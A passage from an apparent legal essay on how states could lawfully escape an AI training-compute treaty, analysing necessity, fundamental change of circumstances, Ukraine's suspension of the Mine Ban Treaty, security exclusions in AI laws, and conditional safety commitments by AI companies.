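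In both sets of cases, a court or tribunal also had time to rule. The Court ruled on Hungary's conduct eight years after the work stopped, and CMS waited almost four years for its award. Money could still compensate for much of the loss. A state that breaks a training cap may finish the run in hours, and a judgment years later could not take away what it had learned. So Sloane's preference for rules designed for a particular field seems the better guide for an AI treaty. Manton's argument is still a reason for drafters to include some lawful way out, because a government whose hospitals are failing will probably break a rule that doesn't have one.

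### A training run after a cyberattack

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, and malware shuts down one party's hospitals and power grids. Engineers restore them, but an AI model keeps rewriting the malware, and the systems fail again within days. The government concludes that it needs a model that can find and fix software flaws faster than the attacker can exploit them. It trains one with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. The run takes less than nine hours in a declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the government then pleads necessity.

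A state pleading necessity does not have to prove who attacked it, because necessity, unlike self-defence and countermeasures, does not depend on what another state did first. This is an advantage in a field where attackers hide their identity. The safety of hospital patients is plainly an essential interest, but a government that wanted to protect its companies' lead in AI would have a much weaker claim.

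The repeated failures are good evidence of a grave and imminent peril. If the engineers had permanently restored the hospitals before the run began, the government would be relying on its fear of another attack, and its position would be close to Hungary's in 1989. Its plea could still succeed if network records showed that the malware remained in the grid and would activate again. An intelligence estimate that a hostile state might strike at some point would not be enough.

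The hardest condition to meet is that the training run was the only way to avert the peril. The government would have to explain why it could not disconnect the affected systems and rebuild them from clean copies, get help from allies, or use a model that already existed. Under the MIRI draft, it would also have to explain why it could not use up to 10^23 FLOP to adapt an existing model, or seek approval to train a new one just below the cap. It could not reject an alternative merely because it was costly or inconvenient. Article 25 does not cover conduct beyond what is strictly necessary, so the government also could not train a model at a thousand times the cap if three times the cap was enough.

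The government would also have to ask for an exception, since the Commission counts action through international organisations among the available ways. If the treaty's technical body could decide within a day, starting the run without asking would probably defeat the plea. The plea would be stronger if the body needed a month to decide and the hospitals had only a week. If the state suspected of the attack held a veto on the draft's Executive Council, the government could also fairly argue that an exception was never available to it.

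Suppose instead that a lawful model below the cap would have stopped four attacks in five. A tribunal that followed CMS could reject the plea because another means was available, while one that followed LG&E might accept that the country needed the stronger defence. The law is unsettled on this point, which could decide the case.

The run must also not seriously impair the essential interests of others. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can find them in other countries' hospitals too, and the states that kept to the cap are now at a disadvantage. The government can point out that developers had trained a model with this much computation before the treaty existed, but that argument weakens with time because better training methods would let the same run produce a more capable model. The government's case would be stronger if inspectors watched the run, and if it used the model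 only for defence and shared the repairs with the other parties. A run large enough to risk creating the superintelligence that the treaty exists to prevent would threaten the international community as a whole, and the plea would fail even if the government's motive were good.

Other parties could argue that the cap excludes necessity by implication, since it is meant to hold when a frightened government wants to exceed it. They could add that the MIRI draft already offers relief through exceptions and withdrawal on twelve months' notice, and that a general plea of necessity would let a state avoid the controls on both. The government could reply that neither mechanism reliably helps with a danger that develops within days. The reply has some force, because the Commission expects an implied exclusion to be clear from the rule's object and purpose. A sentence in the treaty stating whether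 parties may plead necessity would settle the question.

The plea could still fail because of the government's own part in the emergency. Ordinary security lapses are probably too minor to count. Years of ignoring warnings about hospital software would hurt its case more, since the CMS tribunal looked back over two decades of economic policy. If the malware began as a weapon that the government's intelligence service had built and lost, it would be hard to call the contribution peripheral.

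If the plea passes all these tests, Article 27 requires the government to return to the cap once the attack is over. But the government still has the model. If the treaty restricts only training, it can comply from then on and keep a system that no other party could lawfully have built. An offer to delete the model, or to place it under the inspectors' control, would be strong evidence of good faith, but Article 27 does not clearly require one. Compensation would not solve this problem, because it covers only material loss. A state whose networks were damaged when the model leaked could claim for repairs, but a rival that had only fallen behind in AI would probably get nothing.

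## Testing a claim of fundamental change of circumstances

Even a successful plea of necessity leaves a treaty in force, and the state must resume its duties when the emergency ends. A government that wants to escape a training cap for longer, and has no suitable exit clause, will probably turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. If it can show a fundamental change of circumstances, it may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it without committing a breach. Courts have upheld very few such claims.

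### The conditions in Article 62

Article 62 covers only a change that "has occurred" since the parties concluded the treaty, so a government cannot rely on a forecast. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The circumstances that changed must have been an essential basis of the consent of "the parties", in the plural, so a government that signed for private reasons probably cannot rely on them unless the others signed for the same reasons.

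The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations that the parties have yet to perform. This condition concerns what a state has to do rather than what it gains. If a state has promised to sell gas to its neighbour at a fixed price and the market price doubles, the deal becomes worse for the seller, but it still has to deliver the same amount of gas.

A claim that meets all these conditions can still fail in two situations. A state cannot use Article 62 to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, since states could otherwise dispute their boundaries whenever the balance of power shifted. Nor can it cite a change that results from its own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation owed to any other party. A government that had secretly sold AI chips to an outside country, in breach of a compute treaty, could not then cite the resulting threat from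 that country as grounds for leaving.

### Notice and objection

Under Article 65, a state that wants to use Article 62 must notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except when there is special urgency. If nobody objects, it can carry out the measure by sending the others a formal written instrument, as Article 67 requires. Under Article 68, the state can revoke the notice or the instrument at any time before it takes effect, so a government that wins a concession during the wait can withdraw its claim.

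If any party objects, the parties must seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they find none within twelve months, Article 66 allows any party to the dispute to start conciliation. A commission of five then has a year to report, but its recommendations are not binding. Only disputes about peremptory norms can go to the International Court of Justice under Article 66. A contested claim could therefore last more than two years and end without a binding decision, unless the parties had accepted the jurisdiction of a court or arbitrator in another agreement.

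The better reading of the Convention is that an objection keeps the claimant's duties in place, because the claimant may carry out its proposed measure only if nobody has objected. The Convention does not state this outright.

### Three rulings

In 1961 Britain accepted Iceland's twelve-mile fishing limit, and the two governments agreed that either could take a dispute over any further extension to the International Court of Justice. Iceland announced a fifty-mile limit in 1972, and Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear but wrote to the Court that ever more intensive fishing around its coasts had changed the circumstances.

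In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the Court accepted that Article 62 in many respects codifies customary law, but rejected Iceland's claim. It held that to end an obligation, a change must have increased the burden so far that performance becomes "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The obligation at issue was Iceland's promise to let the Court hear disputes over a wider fishing limit, and this was such a dispute. Changes in fishing, such as the increase in trawlers, had not transformed that promise, so the Court did not decide whether they were fundamental. A state must therefore show how the change affects the particular duty it wants to escape.

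Hungary made a broader claim in its dispute over the Danube dams. Besides necessity, it argued that communism had collapsed, that the project had become less profitable, and that environmental knowledge and law had advanced since 1977. In 1997 the Court found that the political system of the time had not been an essential basis of consent, because the treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation. It also found that lower profits had not radically transformed the parties' duties, and that the progress in environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had articles that let the parties take new knowledge into account. The Court considered Hungary's notice of termination premature because it gave only six days' warning.

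The outcome was different in *Racke* (1998), at the European Court of Justice. The European Community had reduced duties on Yugoslav goods under a cooperation agreement. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war, the Community suspended these concessions, and German customs charged Racke, a wine importer, the full duty on wine from Kosovo. Racke argued that the suspension violated international law. The court held that customary law on changed circumstances bound the Community, but that the court would intervene only if the Community's Council had made a manifest error in applying that law.

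The court found no such error. It held that peace in Yugoslavia, and institutions able to carry out the agreement throughout the country, had been essential to the cooperation. Racke argued that some trade continued and that the Community could still have granted the lower duties. The court replied that performance need not be impossible, and that there was no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade while the country was breaking up. This test is easier for the claimant to meet than the one in *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, because the court considered whether performance still served a purpose as well as how burdensome it was.

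Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change since the Vienna Convention entered into force. *Racke* is only a partial exception, because the court decided only that the Council, an institution of the court's own legal system, could reasonably think circumstances had changed fundamentally. Yugoslavia was not a party to the case. A tribunal with two states before it would have less reason to defer to one of them.

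The courts also differed on procedure. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice noted that the parties agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary law. Nine months later, the European court held that the specific steps in Article 65 were not customary and excused the Community from them, after noting that the Community had warned publicly that it might act. Kolb would reconcile the rulings by reading custom to require a state to consult the others first, but without the Convention's stricter procedural limits. Under an AI treaty, a state that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States, would face only the customary duty.

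### Changed duties or endangered interests

In all three cases, the judges looked at what the treaty required and asked how that had changed. Under the older view, which Kaufmann took furthest, the test is whether performing the treaty now endangers the state's vital interests. Kulaga sees this view returning in state practice.

Under *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, danger to a state's existence is relevant to a claim of fundamental change but is not enough to establish it. Iceland had appealed to its vital interests, and the Court referred to a "traditional view" that fundamental changes are those which "imperil the existence or vital development of one of the parties". But the Court treated this view as describing what makes a change fundamental, and still required the change to have radically transformed the treaty's duties.

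The practice itself is weak evidence of a change in the law, because governments under pressure naturally talk about survival and a claim becomes a precedent only if other states accept it. The two readings give opposite answers when a state has renounced a weapon and an enemy attacks it with that weapon. The attack does not change the duty, which is not to use the weapon, but complying may now endanger the state. Ukraine presented this case to the parties to the landmine ban in 2025.

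### Ukraine and the landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Ukraine ratified it in 2005, and Russia never joined. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describe the background in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukraine reported a stockpile of 6.4 million mines in 2006 and had cut it to 3.4 million by 2020. In 2016 and 2018 it called for a solution for members attacked by a non-member, and the lawyers say nobody responded. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian forces used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

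On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention. The government, quoted in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025), argued that Russia had gained an asymmetric advantage through its mass use of mines, which nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined. It said the treaty therefore restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and that Ukraine's survival as an independent state was at stake.

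Withdrawing would not have freed Ukraine from the treaty during the war. Under Article 20, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state engaged in an armed conflict at that point has to wait until the conflict ends. Five of Russia's other neighbours, all at peace, left by this route in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine's parliament instead passed a law on 15 July to suspend the treaty under Article 62, with 299 of the 334 members present in favour. The government's explanatory note presented suspension as a sign of commitment, saying that Ukraine shared the treaty's aims and intended to comply again once the military threat was over. That may well have been sincere, but suspension was also the only option that offered a way out during the war.

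Sources disagree about when Ukraine gave notice, mainly because three events fell within five days. The depositary's circulated text, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), settles the sequence. Ukraine declared the treaty suspended "as of July 17" and made its communication on 18 July, and the United Nations passed it on to the other parties on 21 July. So Ukraine notified the other parties only after declaring the suspension in effect, and did not give them the three months' notice that Article 65 normally requires.

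Ukraine could have argued special urgency, but its circulated communication is a single sentence that cites the Vienna Convention in general, without an article number or a reason. Other governments therefore had to look in Ukrainian domestic documents for the argument based on Article 62. Kolb finds it unclear why the depositary has not addressed Ukraine's reliance on that article.

In those documents, Ukraine cited more than the fact of war. Russia, Britain and the United States had given it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, including a commitment not to use force against it. According to *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Ukraine argued in its draft law that it had relied on these assurances when it joined the treaty, and that the invasion had destroyed an essential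 basis of its consent. In the explanatory note, it added that Russian leaders intended to exterminate the Ukrainians as a nation.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reply that Ukraine may not have imagined a war on this scale, but could have foreseen some armed conflict and accepted a ban that applies in all of them. Kolb considers foreseeability the wrong standard because Article 62 excludes only a change that the parties actually foresaw, which must be proved. Ukraine has a better case under that standard, but the treaty's text is strong evidence against it. The treaty delays withdrawal during an armed conflict until the conflict ends, so the parties plainly had war in mind. They also knew that Russia and other military powers had not joined. Zavorotko and Plotnikov answer that the drafters did not foresee a non-member attacking a member for over ten years. That is probably true,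 but such an attack is a longer and worse case of the armed conflict they had provided for.

Ukraine's claim is even weaker on whether its duties have been transformed. It had promised never to use or keep these mines, and that promise requires the same conduct in 2025 as in 2005, though honoring it has become far more burdensome. Kolb suggests that Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not be at a disadvantage against an enemy outside the treaty. But the treaty prohibits all reservations, so it is hard to infer that the other parties silently accepted such an important condition.

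The treaty's silence about suspension does not help either. Kolb accepts the argument that a state with the right to withdraw must also have the lesser right to suspend, but points out that suspension must then be subject to the same limit as withdrawal, so it could take effect only after the war.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also contend that Article 62 does not apply in armed conflict at all, because under Article 73 the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states. At most, this argument prevents Ukraine from basing its suspension on the Convention. Ukraine might still be able to invoke a customary rule on changed circumstances, but it would have to overcome the same objections, because the text of the treaty it suspended would be the same.

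Self-defence does not provide an excuse either. In its commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission explains that a state defending itself must still observe obligations meant to restrain states in armed conflict. A ban on using a weapon "under any circumstances" looks like a clear example. Necessity is similarly hard to invoke, because the laws of war already take military emergencies into account.

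The suspension therefore seems unlawful, but it is not a pretext like those of 1870 and 1908. The peril was obvious, and Ukraine had not created it. Ukraine had raised the problem years earlier, and its draft law listed criteria for deciding when the war had ended and the treaty would apply again. The signs of good faith are much stronger here than in Russia's repudiation of the Black Sea clauses, but the legal claim is arguably weaker, because the treaty of 1856, unlike this one, had no rule for the situation that Russia cited. Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that further compliance contradicted "the sense of national self-preservation". This describes the motive accurately and shows why the vital-interests reading still attracts governments in real danger.

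The parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) does not list Ukraine among the participants. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes the negotiations as challenging and names Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the governments that had formally objected. The meeting affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further, but imposed no penalty.

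The parties can agree on how to interpret their treaty, and a statement that every participating government accepted carries considerable weight, even if Ukraine's absence makes it harder to call the statement an agreement of all the parties. The meeting is not a court, however. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued beforehand that it could not adjudicate violations and that no other forum appeared to exist.

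It did not change Ukraine's policy. In April 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman again cited Article 51, denied that the decision was about reciprocity, and said the aim was to protect people "here and now", according to LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026). In June, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) complained that Ukraine had not submitted its annual stockpile report, and still described Ukrainian use of mines as a possibility that needed investigation.

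By November the allegation was firmer. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the latest annual Landmine Monitor, reports that Ukraine acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including drone-delivered types. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* adds that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale, and that Ukraine had not submitted a notice of withdrawal by August 2026. The parties scheduled their Twenty-Third Meeting for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

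### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A treaty that caps AI training at 10^24 FLOP would face steady improvement in training methods, a change that involves no aggressor. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 each year, then after about 2.7 years (3^t = 20) a lawful run at the cap would match a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the original methods, which is 20 times the cap. At a factor of 6, this would take about 1.7 years.

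Scher and colleagues use the lower rate. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a factor of 6 is slightly above that range. All these models came from a period when researchers could experiment freely. If the research ban in the MIRI draft reduced the gain to, for illustration, a factor of 1.5 a year, the same erosion would take more than seven years.

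Suppose the treaty has no withdrawal clause, and after three years a party announces that the cap has become meaningless and invokes Article 62. It could plausibly argue that the link between computation and capability was an essential basis of consent, because the parties chose a limit on FLOP only as a substitute for a limit on dangerous capabilities. If the parties had stated this in the preamble, a tribunal would not need to guess.

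But negotiators could hardly claim that the erosion surprised them. Finke assumes that better algorithms and training data will keep improving AI under a cap, and the MIRI draft restricts research for this reason. Even Kolb's stricter standard, which requires proof that the parties actually foresaw the change, would probably be met by the negotiating record. The Danube judgment supports the same conclusion, because the treaty in that case had articles for absorbing new environmental knowledge, and a treaty whose thresholds the parties can revise is similar.

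The party might answer that it foresaw the trend but not the speed. Small differences in the annual rate do compound. Over three years, the effect of a run grows 216-fold at the higher rate and 27-fold at the lower. If the parties had recorded that they expected the lower rate, the difference would at least be unforeseen. But under the reasoning of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic about Ukraine, the difference would not matter, because the parties had foreseen the kind of change and accepted the treaty anyway.

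Ordinary variation in the rate of algorithmic progress would probably not be enough to count as a fundamental change of circumstances. Even a jump as large as the one the transformer brought equals less than two years of progress at a factor of 3 per year. A new method that cut the compute needed for a given level of performance a thousandfold within months would be a much better candidate for an unforeseen change.

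Even then, the party would have to show that the change had radically transformed its duties, and under *Fisheries Jurisdiction* this means showing that they had become more burdensome. The cap still forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, and better algorithms let a complying state do more beneath it, so the burden has arguably become lighter. The state has instead lost some of the protection it gets from its rivals' compliance. *Racke* offers some help, because the European court asked whether there was still any point in performing. A party could say that there is no point in a cap under which anyone can build the systems it is meant to prevent.

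That argument supports lowering the cap more than leaving the treaty. If the cap has become too loose, a government that withdraws to train even larger models makes the danger worse. A sincere government would first propose tighter thresholds, and its claim would become more credible if a rival with a veto repeatedly blocked them.

### A country outside the treaty catches up

Finke thinks one likely case for Article 62 would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. This is a better candidate than algorithmic progress. Governments that accept a cap presumably all believe that no outsider will overtake them, so the absence of a serious outside competitor could well be an essential basis of their consent.

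Whether the change was unforeseen depends on who had joined the treaty. In the agreement Finke considers, the NATO states and China are parties, while other countries keep a smaller but still significant capacity to develop frontier AI. Parties that sign on those terms know that an outsider might catch up, and a tribunal could tell them, as critics told Ukraine, that they accepted the risk. Finke calls that scenario pessimistic and thinks it more likely that every country able to host frontier development would sign. If so, the sudden rise of an outsider would be much harder to foresee. A party's claim under Article 62 would therefore be stronger the more complete the treaty's membership had seemed at the start.

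"A realistic chance" is also a prediction, but Article 62 requires a change that has occurred. An intelligence report that an outsider hopes to buy chips would not meet this condition. An outsider's finished data centre, with enough chips to exceed the cap many times over, probably would, because the competitive position has changed even if the outsider has not yet trained a model there. The party would still have to show that it was not itself responsible for the change, for example because it had let chips through in breach of the treaty's tracking rules.

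As in the algorithm case, the cap would require the same conduct as before. The party's best argument is that restraint among all the capable states is essentially different from restraint while an outsider pulls ahead. Ukraine could say much the same about mines, but the Mine Ban Treaty protects civilians in wars that may well involve non-parties. A compute cap depends far more on mutual restraint, and nothing in its purpose requires the parties to accept military inferiority to an outsider. A tribunal that followed *Racke* might accept this argument, but one that applied *Fisheries Jurisdiction* strictly would probably reject it unless it treated the loss of security as part of the burden of performance. The claim would be easy to make on the vital-interests reading, which is a reason for caution, since nearly any government could describe a rival's AI programme as a threat to its existence.

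Even if the party had a good claim, the procedure could be too slow to help. The notice period is three months, but the outsider can finish its run in hours or weeks, and a single objection could begin a dispute that lasts for years. The party could plead special urgency, which would shorten the notice but would not remove the other governments' right to object. It might then act first, as Ukraine did, and leave them to decide how to respond.

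## Escape clauses in existing AI laws, treaties and company commitments

The governments that wrote the first binding rules on AI used scope exclusions to keep national security and defence outside those rules from the start. A state therefore does not have to prove that circumstances have changed to avoid the rules in these areas. AI companies have instead made some of their safety promises conditional on how their rivals behave.

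### National security and defence

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. Its parties agree to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

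The security exclusion applies on the understanding that the state will still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The defence exclusion has no such condition. The European Commission (2025) traces it to the Statute of the Council of Europe, so it reflects the limits of the organisation's remit more than any judgement about military AI.

Suppose an interior ministry uses AI to score residents as security risks. If the Convention covered this and allowed relief only in an emergency, the ministry would have to show that an emergency existed, tell the other parties, and stop when it ended. Under Article 3(2) it need do none of this, because the Convention's duties don't apply to the scoring in the first place. The ministry can start scoring residents in peacetime and continue for decades. The other parties might not hear of it, since Article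 24 requires reports only on what a party does to apply the Convention. A party that did object could argue that the scoring had nothing to do with national security, but Article 29 leaves such disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar exclusion with a tighter limit. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that an organisation sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if it is a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that supplies the same system to an army and a hospital must still follow the Act when it supplies the hospital. In a declaration reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, the EU undertakes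 to apply the Convention to private companies through the AI Act. Where the Act does not apply, the EU would have to rely on its other laws to carry out the Convention.

A cap on training would work poorly if it depended on the model's purpose. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but a finished model can serve a hospital or an army, and its owner can quickly change the use. If a compute treaty copied either exclusion, a government that wanted a training run above the cap could call it a defence project. It would then not need to invoke necessity or a fundamental change of circumstances, and its rivals could not complain of a breach.

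The Council of Europe's Convention would hardly apply to such a training run anyway. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training falls within that exclusion until the developer releases the model.

### Leaving the Convention

A party can withdraw from (or "denounce") the Convention at any time without giving a reason. Under Article 35, it notifies the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May. The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder because it requires twelve months' notice and includes a supreme-interests condition. The Convention's easier exit probably does less harm, because a state that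 has already kept its security and defence work outside the Convention has little reason to leave in a crisis.

The Convention is not yet in force, so no state has duties under it to escape. It will enter into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. As of late October, Overheid.nl listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the Convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

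### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

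Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower ones that depend on competitors. These commitments appear in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay training and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only while it believes that it has "a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

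Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind. A public promise would matter most then, because commercial pressure not to pause would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to states. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not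 build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

Some critics replied that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start, and that readers had reasonably understood the old text as unconditional. Defenders answered that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That warning is a weak defence, because the public knows very little about when a promise will hold if the company can rewrite it when rivals fall short.

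Another objection, made by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example induces others to race too. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the contribution rule in the law of necessity, so the company could rely on a rival's progress even if its own releases had helped cause it.

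### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could lower the safeguards it required for a type of risk if another developer produced a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The framework used these labels for models that could contribute to severe harm. The company reasoned that the other system would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve less.

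OpenAI's own terms allowed it to lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirmed that the rival had done this and concluded that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they were.

The requirement to remain more protective than the rival would stop two developers from using the clause to undercut each other in turn. It would do little to constrain a developer whose rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is available, each further developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. If five developers reason this way, the combined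 effect could still be large.

### Rival conduct as a changed circumstance

Both companies treat a rival's conduct as a reason to do less than they had planned. A state that left a compute treaty because an outsider had caught up would be making a similar argument, but it would have to satisfy Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

Anthropic's change of February 2026 would have failed that test at the outset, because the company acted on a forecast and not on a change that had occurred. OpenAI's clause comes closer to passing, since it applied only after a rival had acted. But both companies plainly foresaw that rivals might be less careful, and wrote their clauses for that reason. Under Article 62, such foresight would normally defeat the claim. It does not defeat a claim under a written clause, because the parties have agreed in advance what will follow from the event. Negotiators who worry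 about an outsider catching up should therefore name that event in the treaty, as general law is unlikely to help them with a danger they discussed while negotiating.

The burden of proof also differs. If the evidence for a claim under Article 62 is unclear, the state remains bound. Anthropic's commitment to delay arises only when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is near, so the company may continue when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario in the appendix applies. Intelligence about a rival state's AI programme would probably be no better. A treaty that copied this structure would release its parties in most cases where the evidence is unclear.

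The company also decides whether it still has a significant lead, a phrase the policy does not define. It commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers compliance with procedure, not the substance of the company's decisions. Courts have faced treaty clauses that leave such judgements to the state invoking them. Companies face even less scrutiny than those states because no other party can bring a claim.

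Anthropic can also change the conditions. The commitments about competitors apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Under a revision in version 3.4, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate was steady or slowing. The company explains that it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That may be a good technical reason, but the revision also narrowed the circumstances in which the promise to delay would apply. The board must approve such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, but Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice.

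### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, including some to prevent them from hacking into other systems. It also promises an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of these. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the text does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so the companies have considerable freedom in how they keep the promise.

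Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Accounts of the one-page text mention no end date and no procedure for leaving. A company that dismissed its auditor would not have to give notice or a legal justification, though it might have to explain itself to the White House and the press. The accord also sets no limit on the size or pace of training, so a signatory could start a much larger training run without breaching it. The text raises the possibility of turning its measures into law, which would make exit terms matter more.

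One signatory, Anthropic, has taken the most substantial later steps on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development in a roadmap of 19 October. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on future models.

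Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic did not need Appendix A to justify it, because the company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. These steps are evidence that a developer may do more than its written commitments require, even when doing so is costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays", less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. But Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume, and no rival has promised to wait with it.

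### The US-China dialogue

The only recent commitment in this area between the two leading AI powers is modest. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei, who wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, applauded the reporting channel in his November essay.

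A promise to talk hardly needs an exit clause, since either government can leave by declining the next meeting. Under a later treaty, though, a government that feared a rival's secret training run could use the channel to ask for an explanation before claiming an emergency. If the channel was working and the government never used it, it would find it harder to argue that it had no time to ask.

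## Choosing between no exit, withdrawal and temporary relief

A government need not give a reason for dropping a promise to hold talks, but a binding cap on AI training would need rules for leaving. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties* that most treaties have such rules. The rules differ widely, and Huikuri (2023) compares three examples. A member of the International Monetary Fund can withdraw at any time, while the Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no withdrawals in its first three years. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, must keep applying it to existing investments for another 20 years.

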